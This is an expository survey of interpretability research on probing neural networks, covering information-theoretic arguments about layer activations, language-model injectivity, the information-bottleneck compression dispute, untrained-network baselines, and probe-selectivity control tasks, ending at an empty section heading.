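A layer loses information when it gives two different inputs the same activation, or when noise makes their activations overlap. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for every negative input, so a layer of ReLUs gives two inputs the same activation if they differ only in units that output zero for both. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each group and drops the others. A layer whose units can only be on or off holds at most one bit per unit, and a network's final choice among ten classes holds at most about 3.3 bits.

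Even a narrow layer can preserve all the information in its input. If there are 4,096 possible inputs, a layer of three tanh neurons gives each one a different activation for almost any choice of weights. Information loss comes from limited precision. A single neuron stored in 8 bits has only 256 possible values, so it cannot distinguish all 4,096 inputs.

A layer can lose information about the input without losing any about the property under study. For example, a layer that merges two inputs with the same label still holds all the information about the label. Whole layers of realistic networks also seldom merge inputs. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) trained a network with two max-pooling steps to recognise handwritten digits. Even when they kept only the sign of each activation, the entropy of the resulting patterns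 over 10,000 images was close to the maximum of ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training, so nearly every image still had its own pattern.

### Language models as injective functions

Pimentel and colleagues, whose probes of BERT appeared in the previous section, drew the consequence for linguistic structure. Pimentel and colleagues assume that every activation is unique, so that no two sentences, and no two positions within a sentence, ever produce the same vector. A function BERT⁻¹ then exists that turns the activations back into the sentence S. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

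I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech, or any other linguistic property, as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that if probing means measuring mutual information, looking for syntax in the activations makes no sense, because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but none about BERT. They grant that BERT may make the information easier to extract, but mutual information does not measure how easily it can be extracted.

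The argument for the uniqueness assumption is that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector. This would hold if the vectors were random draws from a continuous distribution. But a network computes its vectors, and a network whose weights were all zero would give every sentence the same vector, so the argument also needs a reason to rule out such weights.

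*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing argument for models that read text from left to right and predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. The theorem concerns the activation at the last token of a prompt, after the final layer. It assumes that the network consists of smooth (technically, real-analytic) functions, that its initial weights come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, any two different prompts within the model's length limit give different activations with probability one.

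The proof has three steps:

1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making the last position attend to the first token where they differ. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision.
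3. A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but except on another set without volume it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore never moves the weights onto the exceptional set.

Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same initial vector.

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, which matters for long prompts. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers per activation, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum prompt length of 1,024 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the last activation has at most 2^12,288 possible values, but there are about 2^15,992 prompts of full length, so some of them must share an activation. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, however, and the theorem's conclusion may well hold for all the text anyone will ever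 write.

To look for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last activations of all 5 billion pairs in several models. No pair came within their threshold of 10⁻⁶ at any layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each by every token in the vocabulary. This gave, by their count, more than 343 billion further pairs per model, and none collided. They also found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a case the theorem doesn't cover. These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but the researchers looked where collisions were most likely.

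Their inversion algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt one token at a time. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at the next position. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. But the algorithm needs the model's weights and the activations at all positions. The theorem implies that the last activation alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that activation to future work.

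Language models are invertible only on the inputs they actually receive, not on arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention and normalisation layers are not injective over arbitrary vectors, so a search for any input that reproduces a given output may find one that looks nothing like the original.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information was still present, and that injectivity provides a sound foundation for probing. The first conclusion follows, at least up to rounding. The second is harder to accept because the theorem already holds before the first training step, so the presence of a property of the prompt in the last activation is no evidence that the model has learned anything about it.

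Mutual information can still distinguish layers when a researcher looks at one position at a time. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Before BERT's first attention layer, the activation for "love" depends only on the word and its position, so it gives little indication of whether the word is a subject or an object. Attention then brings in the other words, and the information about the word's grammatical role can rise. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the new activation is no longer a function of the old activation at that position alone. Similarly, when shortcut connections skip layers, a layer's activation no longer depends only on the layer before it, as Alomrani (2021) notes in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*. But once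 an activation identifies the whole text, later layers cannot add information about that text.

### The information-plane dispute

A well-known claim about training rested on differences in mutual information between layers and over time. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted each layer of a network as a point on a chart called the information plane. The axes are I(X;R), the layer's information about the input, and I(T;R), its information about the correct label. According to information bottleneck theory, on which the chart is based, a good layer keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards the rest of the input.

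Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to give a yes-or-no label to patterns of 12 binary digits. All 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. The neurons used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and computed mutual information from the binned values. Across 50 networks with different initial weights, they saw two phases. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. They called the second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training steps, and believed it was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

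However, tanh is strictly monotone. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that for all but a negligible set of weights, a network of such neurons gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own activation, so the true I(X;R) is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Only the information in the binned values fell. If the inputs had been continuous, the true I(X;R) would have been infinite throughout.

A single neuron can show how this happens. Suppose it outputs tanh(wx), where x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the label is the sign of x. Training increases the weight w from 0.5 to 2. The 30 bins are each 0.067 wide.

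| Input x | Output at w = 0.5 | Bin | Output at w = 2 | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.762 | 4 | −0.9993 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.462 | 9 | −0.9640 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 22 | 0.9640 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 27 | 0.9993 | 30 |

The four outputs differ in both cases, so the neuron always carries 2 bits about its input. The binned value falls from 2 bits to 1 because 0.9640 and 0.9993 share a bin. The remaining bit is the label, so the neuron appears to have learned to discard everything irrelevant. Bins of width 0.01 would separate the two outputs again, and the compression would disappear. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same in the original network, where the curves approach a flat line at ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, as the bins shrink.

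Binning also creates differences between layers. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has 900 cells, so its binned information cannot exceed 9.8 bits even if the layer separates all 4,096 patterns. A layer of ten neurons has no such limit in practice. Geiger notes more generally that estimates of mutual information need not obey the data-processing inequality even when the true values do.

Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim differently in 2018, by repeating the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh. The compression disappeared from every layer except the last, which still had a sigmoid output. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that they saw the same contrast in a network for handwritten digits, and also between soft-sign, which levels off at both ends, and soft-plus, which levels off at one. They concluded that compression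 comes from activation functions that level off at both ends and is not inherent to learning.

In the one-neuron example, a ReLU would output 0, 0, w and 2w. It loses information by merging the two negative inputs, and carries only 1.5 bits. As w grows, the two positive outputs move further apart and never share a bin, so the binned value stays at 1.5 bits throughout training, whereas it falls for a neuron that loses no information.

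Others replied that Saxe and colleagues had put too much blame on the activation function. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used estimators that adjust to the range of the activations and found compression with three functions that do not level off at both ends (ELU, Swish and a centred soft-plus), although tanh compressed most. ReLU networks varied with their initial weights. Some compressed, sometimes before any fitting phase, but the average over 50 networks showed no distinct phases. Goldfeld and colleagues also constructed a two-neuron example of compression with leaky ReLU, which never levels off.

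These results make sense if the binned quantity measures clustering. Binned entropy is high when activations are spread over many bins, and it falls when inputs with the same label gather in tight clusters that occupy only a few. Functions that level off at both ends readily produce such clusters by pushing activations into corners, but other functions can produce them too. Goldfeld and colleagues checked this by measuring distances between activations. In the tanh network, examples with the same label moved closer together during training. When they constrained the weights to keep the neurons from levelling off, the tight clusters did not form and the compression disappeared.

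The change Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed was therefore real, but it was geometric. This also weakens their explanation of why deep networks generalise. The constrained network was slightly more accurate on new data (98% against 97%), and its test loss did not rise late in training as the other network's did. Alomrani adds that some exactly invertible networks, which cannot compress in the information-theoretic sense, performed as well as the best networks of their time. Geiger surveyed some twenty studies and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that even Schwartz-Ziv saw no compression phase in later work with Alemi on infinitely wide networks, for which mutual information can be computed.

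### Restoring a meaningful value with noise

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of the problem. In a passage on the role of noise, they explain that mutual information does not reflect the complexity of a deterministic function and that adding a little noise fixes this. However, they binned the activations of their own hidden layers without adding noise.

Goldfeld and colleagues add a small Gaussian random number to the output of every hidden neuron during training and measurement. Nearby activations then become hard to tell apart, so the network itself loses information about which input produced them. I(X;R) becomes finite and depends on the weights. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable at that noise level. In the one-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would leave nearly 2 bits at w = 0.5, where neighbouring outputs are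 at least 0.3 apart, and about 1.1 bits at w = 2, where the members of each pair are only 0.035 apart.

Small amounts of noise barely change the network's accuracy. The digit classifier made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 with 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5. In the noisy version of the original tanh network, the information in one layer rose until the 28th pass through the data and began to fall at around the 80th, when the activations started to cluster. So when there is noise, compression can be a true loss of information.

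Once noise is added, the measured information depends on the noise level, which the researcher chooses, just as it depended on the bin width before. With a standard deviation of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the single neuron would keep nearly 2 bits throughout, because 0.035 is seven standard deviations. If the noise is too large, inputs with the same label are indistinguishable from the start, and the information can only rise as the classes separate. Estimating the information also takes many samples. For one curve, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most 10%, although they found that their results stopped changing at 4 million.

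Many networks are trained with dropout, which adds noise by multiplying activations by random numbers. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that the usual kind, which switches each neuron on or off at random, does not make the mutual information finite if the inputs are continuous. There is always some chance that every neuron stays on, in which case the activation determines the input exactly and the information is infinite. Even if that chance is small, the average is infinite too. If the random multipliers come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the mutual information is finite under mild conditions.

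Adilova and colleagues used an estimator designed for Gaussian dropout and found clear compression in three image classifiers where binning showed none. Dropout noise of this kind is multiplicative, so it grows with the activation. Multiplying all activations by ten therefore leaves the information unchanged, but would greatly change a binned estimate with fixed bins. This compression may therefore not be geometric, although they also allow that binning may have had too few samples to detect it. They consider a link between compression and generalisation questionable, because the layers often kept orders of magnitude more information about the input than about the label. Such measurements are also limited because engineers normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again when people use it.

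### Defining representation by recovery

One response to these theorems is to accept them and say that a network's activations represent the whole input. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines representation in terms of what can be recovered. A readout is a procedure π that takes an activation h and returns a signal. The activation h represents the signal s if and only if π(h) = s, regardless of what caused h.

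The recovery definition leaves out causes so that it can account for misrepresentation. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. If brain activity represented whatever caused it, the activity would represent a rope, and the account could not explain the error. Under the recovery definition, the activity represents a snake, because that is what the person reports, and so it misrepresents the rope. Dreams can also have content under this definition, even though they have no external cause at the time. The definition also fits the practice of neuroscientists who reconstruct images from brain scans.

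However, this definition is too easy to satisfy when the network is injective. Suppose that, at every layer, the function from inputs to activations is injective on the possible inputs. With the inverse of that function as the readout, every activation represents its complete input, whatever the network has learned. The same is true of any property of the input, because a readout can first recover the input and then compute the property. A language model's last activation would represent the topic of the prompt, but also the number of vowels in it and whether that number is prime. Onoo and colleagues do require that a network and readout distinguish signals, meaning that they return the right answer for at least two inputs with different signals. This excludes a readout that always gives the same answer, but it doesn't exclude the readouts described here.

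Misrepresentation also becomes impossible, since the inverse of f is never wrong. In the rope example, the definition gave a sensible result because the readout was the person's own report. A different readout of the same brain activity might return a rope. The definition specifies what an activation represents for a given readout, but not which readout is the right one.

Onoo and colleagues propose another measure, representation size, that does vary between layers. They add noise to an activation and try to recover the input by searching for one whose activation matches the disturbed one. The representation size is the largest disturbance that still permits recovery, where disturbance is one minus the correlation between the original and disturbed activations. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, the search recovered images almost perfectly from activations with a disturbance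 of 0.7, while higher layers tolerated less. In a comparison of eight correctly classified and eight misclassified images, the correctly classified ones had larger representation sizes, especially in later layers.

The theorem does not apply to representation size or to the noisy version of mutual information, because both depend on how far apart activations lie. Representation size therefore depends on choices that have little to do with content. Layers with more dimensions tended to have larger sizes, which is expected if the search averages out noise over many redundant numbers. Images of random pixels had a size of zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues relate this to what the model has learned, but their search for images usually included a component that favours natural-looking results, so the readout may have been unable to produce images of random pixels. They did show that this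 component cannot account for the large sizes in the middle layers, because recovery directly from disturbed pixels tolerated much less noise.

Conclusions about what GPT-2's activations represent can depend heavily on the readout. SIPIT recovered every token of its test prompts, whereas the search by Onoo and colleagues did much better than chance but did not faithfully recover text from GPT-2's disturbed activations. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests differ in noise as well as method. But a researcher who applied the recovery definition could conclude from the first that the activations represent the exact text and from the second that they represent only part of it. Choosing between these conclusions would require a reason to prefer a particular readout, such as that it resembles what the rest of the network can do with the activation.

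## What do these measures give when nothing has been learned?

A network with random weights has learned nothing about its inputs, but decoders often do well on its activations. A probe of an untrained Othello-GPT, for instance, got about 74% of board squares right, compared with 53% for always answering "empty". Researchers call a measurement on a random-weight network with the same architecture as the trained one an untrained baseline. It can be high because the architecture carries much of the input forward even without training, and sometimes makes it easier to decode.

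### How architecture makes content decodable

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the activation it received instead of replacing it. Because of these residual connections, a word's embedding, the vector that first represents it, is still part of the sum at the last layer. Suppose embeddings have 768 dimensions and length 1, and each of 12 random layers adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. A linear decoder can check for a particular word by multiplying the final activation by that word's embedding, number by number, and adding up the results. The total is typically within 0.13 of 1 for the right word and within 0.13 of 0 for any other, so the decoder can almost always identify the word.

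Attention layers bring in context by computing a weighted average over the positions a word has access to. With small random weights, this average is nearly even, so every one of those words affects the activation. Some transformers, such as BERT and GPT-2, also add a vector to each embedding that depends on the word's position in the text, and a decoder can read the position from it. Many newer models instead let position affect the weights in this average. In image networks, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every location and arranges the outputs in the same layout as the image. An object in the upper left therefore changes the outputs in the upper left, whatever the filter's weights, and a decoder can use them to locate the object.

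A random layer can make a property linearly decodable even if it was not linearly decodable from the input. Take two inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label "same" if they are equal and "different" if not. A linear decoder computes a score ax₁ + bx₂ + c and outputs "same" if the score is positive and "different" otherwise. The scores of the two "same" cases add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two "different" cases. To classify all four cases correctly, the decoder would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, so no choice of a, b and c works.

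Now add one ReLU neuron with random weights, say 0.8 and 0.5, and let a residual connection keep the original inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | h = ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂) | h − 0.4x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | same | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | different | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | different | 0 | −0.25 |

The last column is a linear function of x₁, x₂ and h, and its sign gives the label. Nobody chose the neuron's weights to suit the task, and any other weights would work as long as neither is zero.

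*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) states a general version of this result, which follows from older work on random features. If a property is a smooth enough function of the input, a linear decoder can almost certainly recover it from a sufficiently wide random layer, with an average error as small as one likes. The average is over all inputs, not just those used to train the decoder, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal that the layer has learned nothing.

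A simulation tested how wide a layer with random weights has to be for a linear probe to recover the input coordinates. Points were drawn from a square, and their two coordinates were passed through 256 random cosine functions and fed to a small ReLU network. When the network had random weights and about 100 units, the probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of nearly 1, the same as for a trained network. Real networks often have hundreds or thousands of units per layer.

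Kutluozen and colleagues did separate the two networks when they reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variance in the activations a linear function of the coordinates explains. With 1,024 units, this reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained to output the coordinates with a penalty on large weights. In the random network, the coordinates are only a small part of a much larger, curved pattern in the activations. Without the penalty, the trained network's reverse R² fell to 0.78, although an ordinary probe still scored 1.000. In six pretrained vision models, they found more structure than random features would give, but far less than in their best simulated network.

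A low reverse R² does not prove that a network has learned nothing. The score is also low when a network stores a property faithfully along a curve, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. It is low too when a property shares the activation with many others, which must be the normal case in a language model.

### Random sentence encoders

Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and found many kinds of information in activations. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested how much of this kind of information a classifier could find in an untrained network. Their networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. They froze each network and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech or its supertag from the state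 at that word. There were 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which are finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

The table gives the percentage of correct tags for different amounts of classifier training data (100% is about 50,000 sentences). "Word only" means always choosing a word's most frequent tag. The other columns are for the first LSTM layer of an untrained encoder and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences in both directions.

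| Tag and classifier data | Word only | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder achieves more than half of the trained model's improvement over the word-only guess for parts of speech, and nearly two thirds for supertags. On supertags, it slightly beats a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences, which gets 84.9% of them right. This is probably because the untrained encoder has access to the words on both sides, which helped more on this measure than training did.

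Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained state preserves the neighbouring words, and that a classifier with enough data memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training classifiers to name a nearby word from the state, and the untrained encoders did better than every trained one. This explains why the untrained encoder's tagging accuracy falls sharply when the classifier has seen few combinations. It is also good evidence that the trained encoders learned something about syntax, since they predict tags better despite preserving the neighbouring words less well.

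Patterns across layers also need to be checked against untrained networks. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation models was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern in untrained networks, so training need not be the cause.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to a concept the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of them. One version had the model's weights from before training. Two others had random weights with the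 same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these two kept the trained embeddings. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and the SAE used 32 entries for each activation.

They also included a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, so the network could not tell that two occurrences were the same word.

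The interpretability scores came from a language model, which wrote an explanation of each of 100 sampled entries based on the text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether other highlighted words activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. Cosine similarity and explained variance, which measure how closely the SAE rebuilds the activations, were also broadly similar for trained and random networks and often far lower for the noise control. High scores therefore seem to depend more on each word having a consistent vector than on trained weights.

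Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones, the entropy of each entry's activation over words, which is low if the entry responds to a single word. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. For example, one entry from layer 20 of a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations.

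Another common measure is how much worse the network's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A random network cannot provide a useful baseline for this measure, because it predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. Word embeddings may already be sums of a few directions, and multiplying such a sum by a random matrix gives another sum of the same kind, with each direction replaced by its image. Random nonlinear layers may also create this structure. When they passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, an SAE could rebuild the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs already had this structure. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

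Other methods distinguish trained networks from random ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of individual activation dimensions, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. The score was between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained language models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for random copies. In two of the random copies, none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third, 11 did. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between word embeddings that survive random layers. It used only one random copy of each model, so how much these figures vary is unclear.

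### Constant guesses and shuffled targets

Many papers compare a decoder with something simpler than an untrained network. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, studied small world models, which are networks that predict how an environment changes when an agent acts. The environment was a simulation of soft objects under moving forces. Linear probes predicted which of four quadrants the contact was in with 38.4% to 39.7% accuracy. This is slightly worse than always giving the most common answer in the training data, which is right 40.1% of the time. Guessing uniformly at random would be right 25% of the time, but that is a weak baseline here because two of the quadrants make up 84% of the test cases.

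A decoder that beats the constant guess must have learned more than how common each answer is, but its success may not depend on the network having been trained. Probes of the same models told disks from bars with at least 99.75% accuracy, well above any constant guess. But the shape is visible in the input image, so an untrained encoder might well preserve it too.

Subramanian also ran classifiers directly on the simulator's images, which helps explain why a probe fails. Probes could not predict how stiff an object was, but neither could classifiers given the full images. Those classifiers scored 33.0% to 33.5%, about chance for three equally common classes. Stiffness was not recoverable from the images, so the encoder had not discarded it.

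Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used a different reference point. They trained probes to recover positions and velocities from three world models in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and reported each error as a percentage of a shuffled-target control's error. The control is a small network that receives the true physical state but trains on targets in shuffled order, and is tested on the correct targets. Since its inputs are unrelated to its training targets, it can do little better than guess the average. The percentage is therefore close to one minus the FVE, but it uses absolute errors instead of squared ones.

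Most position errors were between 0% and 7% of the control's, and velocity errors between 3% and 22%. Errors this low show that the activations are related to the physical state. But the control doesn't involve a world model, trained or untrained, so comparing against it can't show what training contributed. Some of the models received the true state as input, which even a random layer would have passed along. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show how little decoding can establish here with a test in which nothing was learned. The encoder copied the true state, and they added noise to the predictions of how it would change. The probe's R² stayed at 1 while the predictions and the control of the pole got worse, so they also compare the activations a model predicts with those it later computes from what happened.

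A network's input can matter more than its training. Two of the world models had velocity errors of 10% to 11% on the pole task when given three successive images. Their errors rose to about 130%, worse than the control, when they were given a single image, which does not show motion.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why a guess cannot replace an untrained network as a baseline. A result better than a guess may reflect structure that the model computed or structure already in its input, and only comparison with a random network of the same architecture can separate the two. The paper applied this comparison to an earlier experiment that decoded spatial information from the language model Pythia-160m to look for signs of a world model. It kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them 100 times. Linear probes still reached an R² of about 0.38 at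 the last layer, and the trained layers did only slightly better.

Using 100 random networks instead of one also shows how much the baseline varies by chance. If a trained network were no better than the random ones, it would beat all 100 only about 1% of the time. But since the embeddings in the random networks were trained, the comparison tests only what the layers above them add. Measuring what training as a whole adds requires randomising the embeddings too.

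### Do random networks really contain the information?

One might object that a high baseline is not an error, because the untrained network does carry the information and the decoder correctly recovers it. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE might describe it accurately.

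The objection is correct that the information is present. The theorem that language models give different prompts different activations holds before training as well as after, so random activations can really contain a property of the prompt. The objection is also correct that the information is accessible in cases like the two-input example, where the random neuron let a linear decoder recover the label.

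The claim that training produced the structure depends on what the network would have been like without training. Suppose a probe recovers an object's position with an R² of 0.95 from a trained vision model and 0.93 from untrained copies. A decoder can extract the position from the activations in both cases, but the 0.95 is almost no evidence that the model learned to represent position, because we would expect nearly the same score if it had learned nothing. This matters for claims about world models and understanding, which are usually claims about what a network has learned.

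Equal scores don't show that training changed nothing. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, an ordinary probe scored nearly 1 on both networks even though their activations were organised very differently. Researchers then need a measure that can distinguish the networks, such as the reverse R² or the number of words that activate an SAE entry.

When the trained network does score higher, the size of the gap depends on how the baseline was built. Heap and colleagues found that the trained model resembled networks with re-randomised weights more than it resembled the network at the start of training. They suspect this is because re-randomising preserved the overall size of the weights. The gap also depends on how much data the decoder is trained on. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the trained model's advantage on parts of speech was 3 percentage points with all the data and 20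 with 1% of it.

Even a large gap between the trained and untrained networks shows only that training made the property easier to decode, which can happen without the network computing it. Training might have given Othello-GPT a representation of the board, or only a cleaner record of the moves from which a powerful probe could compute the board.

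## How powerful should the decoder be?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when the language model DeepSeek-R1 settles on its answer to a multiple-choice question. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they trained probes on its activations partway through that reasoning to predict which of four options it would choose. On held-out general-knowledge questions, a linear probe was right 31.85% of the time and an attention probe 87.98%. Chance was about 28%, and an attention probe trained on random labels got 28.24%.

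The attention probe was more powerful than the linear probe, but it also received more input, so its higher score may not be due to its power alone. The linear probe received the activation at a single position in the text. The attention probe received the activations at every position so far, learned how much weight to give each, and pooled them. The 31.85% shows that a linear probe can rarely read the answer from one arbitrary position, and the 87.98% shows that the answer can be recovered from all the positions together. A linear probe on the unweighted average of those activations would have helped to separate the effect of the extra input from that of the learned weights.

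The random-label score that Boppana and colleagues cite is weak evidence that their attention probe reads out information instead of computing the answer itself. If each question gets its own random label, nothing in the training data predicts the labels of new questions, so a probe of any size will score at chance. A better reason to believe their claim is that the probe had fewer than 5,000 training questions across 57 subjects, far too few to learn the subjects themselves.

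### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels can show how well a probe memorises if they recur in the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag each time the word occurred. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout the training and test sets. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is high, the probe's success on the real task probably doesn't come from memorising words.

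They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs. All figures are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with a bottleneck of 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
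| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes' scores differ by at most 0.3 points on the real tags but by as much as 29 points on the random ones. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to a linear probe raises its score by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the 0.1-point improvement could easily come from memorisation. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all made probes for this task more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make them more selective.

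Hewitt and Liang found less selectivity when the task was to predict which other word each word depends on. For the control task, they randomly chose whether each word in the vocabulary would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two activations together using a matrix of weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. They acknowledge that the larger probes may recover some syntax that a bilinear probe cannot.

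### What a linear probe can memorise

Linear probes have a reputation for being too simple to learn a task by themselves, but in high dimensions they can memorise a great deal. Suppose a researcher has 4,000 training examples, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers and a yes-or-no label. The probe has 4,096 weights and a constant c. To give each example a score of +1 or −1 according to its label, it has to satisfy 4,000 equations of the form

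w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + c = ±1

with 4,097 unknowns. If no activation in the set is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. The probe can therefore get every training example right even if the labels came from coin tosses. With 8,194 examples, twice the number of unknowns, a linear probe can still separate half of all possible labellings, provided that the activations have no special alignment. Real activations often lie close to a smaller space, so a perfect fit may need very large weights, and a penalty on large weights then limits the memorisation.

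Testing on held-out examples reveals this kind of memorisation, because labels set by coin toss for old examples don't help a decoder predict the labels of new ones. The test does not reveal memorisation of items that recur across examples, such as words. A linear probe with 1,024 inputs got 71.2% of the random tags right on held-out sentences because most of the words in them had also occurred in training.

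### What the control score measures

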